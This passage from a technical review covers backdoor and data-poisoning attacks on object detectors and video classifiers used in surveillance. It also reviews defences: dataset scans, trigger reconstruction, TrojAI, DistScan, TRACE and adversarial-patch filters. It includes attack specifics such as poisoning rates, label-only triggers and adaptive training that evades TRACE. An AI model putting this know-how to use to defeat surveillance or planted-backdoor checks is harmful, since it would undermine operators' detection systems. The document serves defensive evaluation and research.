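| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

At the same 30% rate, Chan and colleagues had reported success rates of 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC for YOLOv3. The VOC figure may be a misprint, because they write that relabelling all objects succeeded less often than relabelling one in every case, yet they report 75.7% for both with YOLOv3 on VOC.

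Dataset size probably explains part of the gap. Thirty per cent of 1,456 images gives at most 437 examples of the patch, whereas 30% of COCO gives tens of thousands. The TNO researchers also used a different patch.

It is doubtful that the detectors learned to respond to the patch at all. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for military trucks about as frequently in clean images as in patched ones, and sometimes more frequently. A detector that had learned only from the false labels would behave this way. If 40% of the tanks in the training data are labelled "truck", the detector will tend to mistake any tank that is slightly hard to recognise for a truck.

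The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't separate errors caused by the trigger from errors the detector would make anyway. Suppose a poisoned detector classifies 40 of 100 tanks as trucks when the patch is present, and 38 of the same tanks as trucks when it is absent. The ASR is 40%, but the patch accounts for only two percentage points. Subtracting the error rate on clean copies of the same images would give a much better estimate of the trigger's effect.

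The results also suggest that the attacks succeeded mainly because of the false labels. Patch size had no consistent effect on the ASR, but the poisoning rate had a large one. Averaged over patch sizes, the ASR rose from 22% at the 30% rate to 43% at the 40% rate for YOLOv3, and from 23% to 43% for YOLOv10. YOLOv10's unusually high ASR of 39.4% came with its lowest F1 score at the same poisoning rate, as one would expect if false labels caused both. Labels alone are less likely to explain YOLOv3's 52.2%, which came with the largest patch and an F1 score of 71.5, the second highest at that rate, so the patch may have contributed there.

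Even in that case, the attack would be hard to hide. F1 on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, which anyone with a correctly labelled test set would notice, and a person looking through the training images would soon find tanks labelled as trucks. The results support the conclusion that mislabelling 30% or more of a small dataset damages the detector trained on it better than they support Liezenga and colleagues' broader conclusion that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet.

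The pictures were also unlike most military surveillance footage. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground and showed the vehicles large in the frame. The researchers added the patches by computer in both training and testing.

### Objects detected under two classes

Success rates can also be misleading when the detector has learned the trigger. Many detectors score each class separately and apply non-maximum suppression within each class, so they can output two boxes for one car, such as "person" with a confidence of 0.9 and "car" with 0.7. The usual ASR for relabelling counts this as a success because the detector found the target class, even though an alarm set to respond to cars would still go off.

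Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *BadDet+*. They repeated the relabel-one attack on COCO with FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO. The attack success rate was over 99% for all three detectors, yet FCOS still detected 75.94% of the attacked objects under their true class. An attack with a 99% success rate could therefore fail to stop a vehicle alarm about three times in four.

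Some studies that try to make objects vanish have a similar problem. They report the drop in mAP instead of counting the objects that vanished. Duplicate or badly placed boxes also lower mAP, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that objects have disappeared.

Dunnett and colleagues counted hidden objects one by one and found that attacks that only altered the training data gave very uneven results. They then assumed that the attacker also controls the training process. Their own method adds a term to the loss that grows whenever the detector is confident about the true class of an object with the trigger, which someone who can only edit the dataset can't do. The table gives results on COCO, with four data-only methods in the second column.

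| Detector | Objects hidden, poisoned data only | Objects hidden, control of training | Relabelled objects still found under their true class, poisoned data only | The same, control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 28.7–55.2% | 97.0% | 75.9% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.2–61.9% | 98.5% | 44.7% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 32.2–97.9% | 97.6% | 58.3% | 1.5% |

When the attacker controlled training, the attack success rate was between 97% and 99% for both hiding and relabelling objects. Poisoning more of the data did not have the same effect. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced some duplicate detections when the researchers poisoned every eligible image. For the two vanishing attacks they tested at higher poisoning rates, success improved little unless accuracy on clean images fell a lot.

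Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning data alone is unreliable. It can still do harm, though. Two data-only methods hid over 97% of objects from DINO. On a traffic sign dataset, the original BadDet relabelling attack worked better on YOLOv5 than the version in which the attacker controls training, with an attack success rate of 96.6% against 92.0% and fewer duplicates. Since surveillance systems use many different detectors, an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset can't know how well the backdoor will work in any given one.

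### From digital triggers to real ones

Dunnett and colleagues also tested photographs of real traffic signs with physical triggers attached. When they controlled training and kept the triggers in the same position as in training, they hid 93% to 98% of signs in digital tests but 60% to 85% in the photographs. The data-only methods hid between 0.5% and 70% of the photographed signs, depending on the method and the detector.

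Part of the difficulty is that a trigger works less well when its position or size differs from training, and an intruder walking past a camera can't keep a sticker at one size in one corner of the frame. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a trigger in the top-left corner of every poisoned image. When they moved the trigger to 144 positions across the picture, the average ASR was only about 4%. In a separate test, the ASR was highest, at 87%, when the trigger was the same size as in training, and it fell when the trigger was larger or smaller.

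Varying the trigger during training removes much of this weakness. Chan and colleagues got similar success rates with triggers at random positions, as long as the training images also had them at random positions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues used pictures of a mug at several sizes, positions and angles, and report that the backdoor then worked across the image. A physical trigger is therefore possible, but the attacker has to prepare for the conditions in which the camera will record it.

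### Annotators, suppliers and buyers

An attacker who can only change labels may still be able to plant a backdoor. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) left every COCO image unchanged and used an arrangement of two objects, a person under an umbrella, as the trigger. They changed the labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training images (1.5%) so that the person became a stop sign or disappeared. In tests on YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, using nine videos filmed with a phone from up to 17 metres away, the attack success rate was above 95%.

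This is the best evidence that false labels alone can plant a reliable backdoor. The 1.5% rate is too low for general confusion from mislabelling to explain the result, though such confusion might explain the result of the TNO test. The filmed evidence is still limited, since 17,100 frames at 60 frames a second is less than five minutes of video. The attacks targeted people and umbrellas, not vehicles. The attacker can't add examples, so the dataset must already contain enough pictures of the chosen arrangement.

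The result matters for anyone who pays outside workers to label footage, as Oh and colleagues did for much of the VIRAT surveillance dataset. Spot checks would probably catch a 30% rate of false labels quickly. At 1.5%, a random sample of 100 images would contain no false labels about 22% of the time, and a checker who found a missing box on a person under an umbrella might take it for a careless mistake.

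A company that trains the model has far more power than an annotator because it can change the loss as well as the data, and it doesn't have to keep the poisoning rate low. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half of the training images in their main tests. That would be obvious in a published dataset, but a supplier who delivers only the finished model never has to show the buyer the data.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*. They attacked SAM2, a model that outlines an object throughout a video after a user points to it. Ordinary poisoning made the outline disappear in at most about 5% of attempts. When the researchers controlled training, the figure rose to as much as 95.3% with 5% of the data poisoned. They argue that ordinary poisoning failed because the user's prompt kept the model's attention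 on the object instead of the trigger.

A buyer who tests the finished model on clean footage will learn little about backdoors, because no number of images without the trigger can set one off. A lower score than expected might be a clue. When the attacker controlled training, the vanishing attack lowered the mAP of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by only about one point, but it lowered DINO's from 50.4 to 44.4. The buyer would notice that drop only if they knew what DINO should score when trained without the attack.

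Further training on the buyer's own footage may not help either. The detectors in the last column of the BadDet table were trained on poisoned COCO images and then on clean VOC images. The backdoors that relabel objects mostly faded, but those that invent or hide objects survived. Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor with only 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, and in most cases it still hid more than 40% of signs.

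For a surveillance operator, the origin of the model matters at least as much as the origin of the data. Checking a dataset protects an operator who trains the model in-house, but not one who buys the weights. That buyer has to rely on scanning the model for backdoors or on records of how the supplier trained it. In either case, the attack still requires someone to bring the trigger into the camera's view.

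### Poisoned video classifiers

Zhao, Ma and colleagues, whose 30 poisoned clips were an example above, were the first to plant a backdoor in a video classifier. They kept the correct labels, which made the attack much harder. An existing clean-label method for images had an attack success rate of 78.2% on small images from ten classes but only 1.1% on UCF-101 videos. Video gives the model far more pixels to learn from, and with 101 classes there are few examples of each.

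The existing method combined a fixed trigger with perturbations that obscured the real action in the poisoned clips, so that the model relied more on the trigger. Zhao, Ma and colleagues kept the perturbations but replaced the fixed trigger with a pattern computed to push an unpoisoned classifier towards the target class. The ASR rose to 82.2% for the class "apply eye make-up" and ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% across ten target classes.

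Because the trigger is itself an adversarial pattern, some of the attacks might have succeeded even on a classifier trained only on clean clips. Poisoning clearly contributed, though, since the ASR dropped sharply when the researchers poisoned less than 20% of the class. It also dropped when they poisoned more than 70%, and was almost zero at 100%. They attribute this second drop to the classifier having too few clean clips to learn what the class normally looks like.

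The attack was much weaker on a classifier that used only motion. With 70% of the class poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.2% for a network that processed the movement between frames, 68.5% for one that processed the frames themselves, and 54.7% for the two combined. Surveillance models that depend on motion may therefore be harder to poison with this kind of pattern, although a trigger designed for motion could work better.

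Attacks that change the labels need much less effort. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (Hammoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) poisoned 10% of the clips and used ordinary video faults as triggers. It assumed that the attacker trains the model. It tested the I3D classifier on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions that people can recognise by ear.

| Trigger | ASR over three datasets | Change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
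|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.2–98.8% | −1.6 to +1.1 |
| Compression glitches | 98.5–99.9% | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Motion blur | 97.5–99.9% | −1.4 to +0.8 |

An operator who saw such a clip would probably blame the camera or the network. The disadvantage for the attacker is that surveillance video often lags, blurs and breaks up, so a backdoor tied to one of these faults would also go off by accident. If a classifier labelled footage as "normal" whenever the connection was poor, the operator might notice the pattern or accept it as a limitation of the system. Hammoud and colleagues added the faults to short clips by computer and did not test how often natural faults would set off the backdoor.

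They also found a partial defence for buyers who outsource only some of the work. Averaging the outputs of a poisoned video model with those of a clean audio model lowered the ASR for the three natural triggers to between 63% and 69%. Many surveillance cameras record no sound, but a second video model from another source might have a similar effect.

None of these poisoning studies trained a model on surveillance footage. The detector studies used photo collections, traffic signs and TNO's vehicle pictures, and the classifier studies used short action clips. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023), which spreads its trigger over the whole clip, also used UCF-101. Mumcu and colleagues attacked anomaly detectors on campus footage, but they disrupted the video only after training.

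Surveillance training sets differ from these collections in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Many contain long stretches of nearly identical footage from a few cameras, so a model might easily learn an unusual trigger. They also contain few examples of the events the model is meant to detect. Poisoning 0.3% of UCF-Crime would mean altering only about six videos. But its labels cover whole videos, so a trigger that appears for a second or two might have little effect on what the model learns.

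## Tests for poisoned data and tampered models

A developer who trains a detector can inspect the training images for poisoning. A buyer can test whether a finished model contains a backdoor, and the operator of an installed system can check each frame for a trigger. These checks require different access. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a buyer who has one copy of the model and a few clean images, but can't see the training data or the weights. It names only two earlier methods that work under all those limits, both for image classifiers.

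### Checking the training images

AutoDetect, from the TNO study of military vehicles, looks for patches in a dataset before anyone trains on it. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenery fairly well and unfamiliar patterns badly. The check has four steps:

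1. Rebuild the image and measure the error at each pixel.
2. Average the error over every square of 25 × 25 pixels in the 320 × 320 image.
3. Take the square with the highest average.
4. Flag the image if that average is unusually high compared with squares from clean images.

Liezenga and colleagues blended a 25 × 25 patch into a copy of every test image, so half of the images were poisoned. AutoDetect's AUC for telling poisoned images from clean ones was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on PASCAL VOC and 0.941 on their own vehicle images. PAD, a method for locating adversarial patches, scored 0.633, 0.725 and 0.902 on the same datasets. Four methods from factory inspection scored between about 0.5 and 0.64 on COCO, probably because they rely on clean images looking much alike.

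These results depend on the patch being about as large as the squares. Suppose the average error is 0.02 on scenery and 0.10 on the patch. A square filled by the patch has an average error of 0.10, but a square containing a 10 × 10 patch, which covers only 16% of it, has an average of 0.033. Foliage in a clean image might easily exceed that. The table shows the effect on COCO.

| Patch width (pixels) | AUC with 25-pixel squares | AUC with squares the size of the patch |
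|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.632 |
| 15 | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 40 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

A defender doesn't know the patch size in advance. Running the check at several sizes would help, but each extra size adds false alarms. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that very small patches may be too weak to poison a detector, but their attack experiments can't settle this because false labels seemed to cause most of the damage at every patch size.

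A patch showing a banana was harder to find than one with a chessboard pattern on all three datasets, so an attacker who knew about AutoDetect could look for a patch that the autoencoder reconstructs well. Liezenga and colleagues did not test such an attacker or train a detector on the filtered data to see whether the backdoor was gone. AutoDetect also can't find an attack that changes only the labels, such as the one triggered by a person under an umbrella, because the images contain nothing unusual.

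AutoDetect is lightweight and fairly easy to use. The same autoencoder, trained on COCO, worked on all three datasets, and 99 clean images were enough to set the baseline for the vehicle pictures. Someone has to check those 99 images by hand, but that is much less work than checking the whole dataset.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A buyer who has only the model can search for a pattern that sets off a backdoor. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes the standard method, trigger inversion, which starts from a few clean images and looks for one change that makes the model assign all of them to the same class. For a suspected target class t, the search can be written as:

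minimise Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + σ·|m| over the clean images x

Here p is the pattern, m sets how much it replaces each pixel, and σ penalises large patterns. Almost any model will output "truck" if a picture of a truck covers most of the image, so finding a pattern that works is only weak evidence of a backdoor. But if a 30-pixel pattern is enough for "truck" while every other class needs about 600, the model probably has a backdoor that makes it output "truck".

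The search works only if the real trigger resembles what the software is looking for. *BEAGLE* found that a method can work on one kind of backdoor but fail on another. For example, a search for a small patch is unlikely to find a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture.

The formula also requires gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. Popovic and colleagues avoid this by starting with a random pattern, changing it step by step, and keeping the changes that make it work better. They occasionally accept a worse pattern so that the search doesn't get stuck. Their method needs only the model's outputs, but they designed it for image classifiers.

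Detectors are harder than classifiers to search for triggers because a trigger can make a detector miss, falsely report or mislabel any of many objects. ODSCAN (2024) narrows the search by assuming that the trigger is a local patch that makes the detector mistake one particular class for another. It needs access to the model's weights.

### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested such methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The organisers trained 19,264 models of many kinds and planted backdoors in about half of them. Competing teams submitted software, which the US standards institute NIST ran on models they had never seen.

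Two rounds covered object detectors, with 432 models in August 2022 and 486 in February 2023. The backdoors made bounding boxes disappear, appear, move or change class. A Purdue-led team that included some of ODSCAN's developers reached an AUC of 0.96 in the first of these rounds and 0.93 in the second by reconstructing triggers.

These results are more reliable than most because the test models were hidden from the teams, but the teams still had advantages that a buyer lacks. The organisers who made the test models also gave them example models labelled as clean or backdoored, 144 in the first round and 121 in the second. The triggers were mostly coloured or textured polygons, so the teams also knew roughly what to look for.

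False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A clean but badly trained model can misclassify images so readily that a scan finds what looks like a trigger, and an ordinary adversarial patch can also cause a false alarm. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without any tampering, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker might exploit such a shortcut just as they would a planted backdoor, so the alarm can be useful, but it doesn't prove that the supplier did anything wrong.

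Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were fast and worked best on small models. Trigger reconstruction was slower but held up better as models grew, and was arguably the most successful approach, according to the final report. A method that worked on one kind of model often failed on another.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack success rate (ASR) it eliminated by the share of clean accuracy it preserved. If a repair cuts the ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On classifiers of street signs, the method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. But SRI had trained its method on 288 example models, half of them backdoored, and the programme never held a removal round for object detectors.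 Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, and recommend combining model tests with careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, and monitoring during use.

### Counting a detector's proposals

A backdoor can also affect a detector's output on clean images. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* introduced DistScan in August 2026. DistScan compares the mix of classes that a detector proposes before non-maximum suppression with the mix in its training data. If half of the labelled objects in training were cars, roughly half of the proposals should be cars. Poisoned training shifts these shares. For instance, a backdoor that relabels everything as "truck" tends to increase the share of trucks even when no trigger is present.

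DistScan runs the detector on a few hundred clean images, discards boxes with almost no confidence, and works out the share of each class, q. It then compares q with the shares in the training data, p, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose the training data contained 50% cars, 40% people and 10% trucks. A detector that proposes 48%, 41% and 11% scores about 0.0003. One that proposes 40%, 30% and 30% scores about 0.033, more than 100 times as much. DistScan flags a detector if its score exceeds a threshold.

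The main test used 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO or VOC. Of these, 72 were clean and 216 had backdoors that affected the whole scene by relabelling objects, hiding them or filling the picture with false ones. DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy. ODSCAN classified every model as clean and so scored 50%, because each comparison used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

ODSCAN was poorly suited to this test because it searches for a solid-colour patch that changes one particular class to another, whereas some triggers were chessboard patterns and the attacks affected every class. But it also did poorly in 18 other combinations of attack and detector, including backdoors that affected single objects, where its mean AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for DistScan. The gap between 0.58 and the Purdue team's 0.93 and 0.96 suggests that successful trigger reconstruction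 depends heavily on knowing what kind of trigger to expect.

DistScan's 96.99% is also too high, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same 288 models. They seem to have chosen a separate threshold for each attack. For YOLOv5 on COCO, the false-alarm rate was 5.6% in the comparison with one attack and zero in the other two, although the clean models were the same. A buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't adjust the threshold for it. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in the main test.

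Other settings matter just as much. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the minimum confidence for a box from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut DistScan's accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. On VOC, DistScan had to run the same detector on cropped pictures of single objects, because its average accuracy fell from 96.3% to 67.6% with whole images. A buyer with an unfamiliar type of detector would have to find suitable settings without a collection of backdoored models to test them on.

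DistScan doesn't need the weights, but it does need the detector's raw proposals and the class counts from training. A dishonest supplier could report false counts that match the altered proposals. A supplier who knew about the check could also train the detector to keep its proposals close to the true counts. The main experiments tested neither possibility.

### Checking frames for triggers

If a backdoored model passes these tests, the operator may still be able to detect the trigger when it appears. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a check called TRACE that uses only the detector's normal output. TRACE makes two kinds of change to each image and measures how the detector's confidence responds.

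One way TRACE checks an image for triggers is to blend in faint pictures of other backgrounds. A detector's confidence in a real car usually varies with the background, but its confidence in a false object created by a trigger stays almost the same. Confidence in real stop signs is also steady, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures to avoid flagging real signs.

When a trigger hides an object, the detector draws no box around it, so TRACE has no confidence score to measure. TRACE therefore pastes a stop sign in many positions and checks how well the detector finds it. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near the trigger. If the sign covers the trigger, the detector may find the hidden object again.

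Across 42 backdoored detectors, TRACE had an average AUC of 0.897 and an average F1 score of 88.0 out of 100. Detector Cleanse, the check proposed with BadDet, had an average AUC of 0.63 to 0.66, depending on the detector and dataset. On COCO, TRACE did worst, with an AUC of 0.750 to 0.817, when the trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person with an umbrella. At its recommended settings, TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per image, or 2,400 times a second for video at 30 frames a second.

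Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly how TRACE worked and controlled the detector's training. This attacker trained the detector to respond to each kind of change in the same way whether or not the trigger was present. The table shows the results for three levels of priority the attacker gave to evading TRACE.

| Effect of the backdoor | Low priority | High priority | Highest priority |
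|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an object | AUC 0.942, ASR 97.5% | AUC 0.747, ASR 84.3% | AUC 0.620, ASR 73.3% |
| Hides an object | AUC 0.851, ASR 89.3% | AUC 0.576, ASR 75.2% | AUC 0.594, ASR 58.3% |
| Relabels an object | AUC 0.929, ASR 94.7% | AUC 0.702, ASR 81.0% | AUC 0.614, ASR 68.1% |

When the attack gave high priority to evading TRACE, TRACE was only slightly better than guessing, and the backdoor still hid objects in 75.2% of attempts. An intruder would probably accept a less reliable backdoor in exchange for evading TRACE. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that this loss of reliability makes TRACE resistant to such attacks.

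TRACE can only flag a frame, which leaves the operator without a usable detection. *ODPure* (September 2026) is designed to recover the correct boxes instead. It makes many copies of the image with different kinds and strengths of noise, blur or simulated weather, and repairs each copy with a diffusion model. The detector then runs on each repaired copy, and a vote among overlapping boxes determines which to keep.

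The vote can separate real objects from triggers because real objects become harder to detect by roughly the same amount under every kind of damage, whereas a trigger may survive one kind and fail completely under another. If the detector finds a car in nine out of ten damaged copies and a false stop sign in three, a majority vote keeps the car and drops the sign.

In a misclassification attack on COCO, the trigger had reduced the detector's mAP to 0.4. ODPure raised it to 52.0 and cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.5%. Using only one kind of damage to the image is not enough. In one example with a hiding attack, the ASR was still 30.0% after a single blur and repair, and mAP had fallen from 78.3 to 51.5.

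These figures come from ordinary attacks, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker trained the trigger to survive the same range of damage. Repairing many copies of every frame with a diffusion model is probably too slow for live video, but an operator could use this method on a few frames that another check had flagged.

### False alarms when tampering is rare

Most of these tests used equal numbers of clean and tampered examples. In practice, tampering is probably much rarer, which makes each alarm less reliable. Suppose that 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and that a test catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 3% of clean models. These rates are illustrative, not measured. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

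| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 97 | 3 |
| 9,900 clean models | 297 | 9,603 |

Only 97 of the 394 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. If half of the models had backdoors, 97% of the test's alarms would be correct. A pass is more informative because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.03%.

A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. About 94 backdoored models and 9 clean ones would fail both tests, so 91% of the models that failed both would be backdoored. But TrojAI's experience suggests that the mistakes would often coincide, because a badly trained model can set off several kinds of scan.

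A false-alarm rate as low as 3% is also hard to confirm. Each DistScan comparison used 18 clean models, and a test that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would still flag none of 18 about one time in 20.

False alarms are more serious when a test checks a finished model than when it checks training data. A developer with a large dataset can discard 3% of the clean training images with little harm, although an autoencoder is most likely to flag unusual pictures, which may include the rare vehicles that are most important for training the detector. Wrongly rejecting a finished model may lead to a dispute with an honest supplier.

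At a 3% false alarm rate, the attack detector VLAD would produce 54 false alarms an hour on live video, even if it checked only one frame every two seconds.

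## Benchmarks of methods that find and remove patches

An operator who can't retrain a detector can put a filter in front of it. The filter looks for adversarial patches in each frame and covers or repairs any it finds.

### Four ways to find a patch

One approach is segmentation, which labels each pixel as patch or not. The SAC filter from *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses a network trained to do this on images with known patches.

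PAD also outlines patches, but it needs no examples of them. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, look for two clues. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one small window of the image reduces uncertainty about the window next to it:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If window A has an entropy of 6 bits, and 4 bits of uncertainty remain once window B is known, their mutual information is 2 bits. A low value suggests that one of the windows doesn't belong in the image. The other clue is image quality. A patch often has a different compression history from the rest of the image, so compressing the image again changes the patch by a different amount. PAD combines both clues and then uses SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to find the patch's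 exact edges.

A second approach is to train an object detector to draw boxes around patches. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" as an extra class to YOLOv2, while NAPGuard uses a separate detector that also learns to find natural-looking patches.

LGS and Jedi rely on more general signs of a patch. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi masks areas of high entropy. In its simplest form, the entropy of a window is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels at each brightness level. A window of one shade has 0 bits of entropy, and one with four equally common shades has 2 bits. Foliage can also have high entropy, and a smooth patch may have neither sign.

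The remaining approach uses generative models. In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built NutNet, an autoencoder trained only on clean images, much like the one in AutoDetect. It splits the image into blocks roughly the size of a patch and masks those it reconstructs poorly. *DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model both to find the patch and to fill the area with plausible content. A later paper on the same method, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), shows that the model must add enough noise to remove the patch but not so much that it changes the rest of the picture.

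### One image through SAC

Suppose a person holds a square patch that covers 100 × 100 pixels of the image. SAC processes the image as follows:

1. The segmentation network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks those above 0.5. In this example, it marks 8,000 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and 500 pixels elsewhere.
2. SAC compares the marked area with every possible square of several set sizes. It keeps a square if the number of pixels on which the two disagree, divided by the square's area, is no more than a limit γ.
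3. It paints every square it has kept black.
4. The detector runs on the result.

The true square differs from the marked area by 2,500 pixels (2,000 missed and 500 marked by mistake), or 25% of the square's area. If γ is 0.3, SAC keeps that square and covers the whole patch, even though the network missed a fifth of it. SAC also keeps squares shifted sideways by up to about three pixels, so the black area is slightly larger than the patch.

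This step's guarantee holds only if the network marks the patch's pixels reasonably well. If it marked just 5,000 of them, the disagreement would be 55%, and SAC would reject the true square. When SAC finds no square, it gradually raises γ, but it eventually stops and assumes there is no patch.

The black square also hides whatever was behind the patch, so the detector has to recognise the person from what remains, such as the head and legs.

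### The APDE benchmark

The inventors of these filters tested them on different patches and detectors, so the results are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. It used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and applied these to photographs from INRIA Person and COCO. The resulting dataset, APDE, has 94,000 images of 416 × 416 pixels. The attacker had white-box access to each detector but didn't take the defence into account in the main test.

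The table gives the AP for people when the patches were meant to hide them. It leaves out two defences with mathematical guarantees, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, which Zheng and colleagues tested separately. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector's network.

| Filter | Approach | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.044 s |
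| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32.1 s |
| Ad-YOLO | Patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.062 s |
| NAPGuard | Patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.459 s |
| LGS | General signs | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.832 s |
| Jedi | General signs | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.419 s |
| Zmask | General signs | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.417 s |
| NutNet | Generative | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.071 s |
| DIFFender | Generative | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.24 s |

PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet score about the same on average, but NutNet is clearly better in the worst case and much faster. No approach is best overall, since each includes at least one filter with a mean AP of about 63 or less. DIFFender's low score may be partly because it was originally tested on image classifiers.

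Results differed widely between detectors, which the averages do not show. Without a filter, AP ranged from 4.6 for Deformable DETR to 65.1 for YOLOv7. NutNet raised Deformable DETR's AP to 66.6 but slightly lowered YOLOv7's, to 63.7. A filter can therefore lower the AP of a detector that already performs fairly well without one.

Several filters are too slow to check every frame of live video. PAD would take about 16 hours to process one minute of footage at 30 frames a second (1,800 frames), so it is suitable only for checking a few stills. SAC could process about 23 frames a second, Ad-YOLO 16 and NutNet 14, so each could check every second or third frame. NAPGuard could only just keep up with a camera that records two frames a second.

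These speeds are for small images. A 1920 × 1080 frame has 12 times as many pixels, and shrinking it to 416 pixels across could make a distant person too small to detect. *AntiStyler* presents a newer filter, intended for real-time use, that masks pixels with a random-looking style.

### Finding the patch and recovering the person

NAPGuard located patches most accurately in the benchmark, but the attack success rate was lowest with NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Zheng and colleagues measured location accuracy by the IoU between the filter's mask and the true patch. Against the T-SEA patch, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 77% and PAD's only 24%, but the resulting APs were fairly similar, at 79.2 and 73.6.

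In a hypothetical example, a patch covers 2,500 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 7,500 pixels of empty background has an IoU of 0.25, but it removes the patch and leaves the person visible. A mask that covers 2,000 pixels of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.8, but the remaining 500 pixels may still fool the detector.

Patch size has a similar effect. The filters found large patches more easily than small ones, but AP after removal was lower for large patches, probably because a larger mask hides more of the person.

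Accurate location would matter more if the system raised an alarm whenever it found a patch, as Liu and colleagues suggest doing with SAC's masks. An operator might well want to know that someone is carrying an adversarial patch, even if the detector can't find the person. The filter would then need a very low false-alarm rate on posters and patterned shirts, which AP for people doesn't measure.

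### Patches that look natural

Some attacks use image generators to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. The table compares two of these attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, with T-SEA and AdvPatch, the cardboard patch from 2019. The figures are average precision (AP) for detecting people.

| Patch | No filter | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
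| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against, since the filters improved AP much less with these patches, and SAC barely changed it. But these patches lowered AP much less before filtering, which left less room for improvement. In this test, an attacker facing SAC or PAD would still do better with the conspicuous cardboard patch.

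Natural-looking patches can be more effective against other detectors. When Jing and colleagues tested one on YOLOv5s, AP was 29.7 without a filter, 29.8 with SAC and 58.4 with PAD. SAC had been trained on noise-like patches. On Faster R-CNN, it found all the noise-like patches and about a third of the printable ones, but for five of the six natural-looking types it found fewer than 2%.

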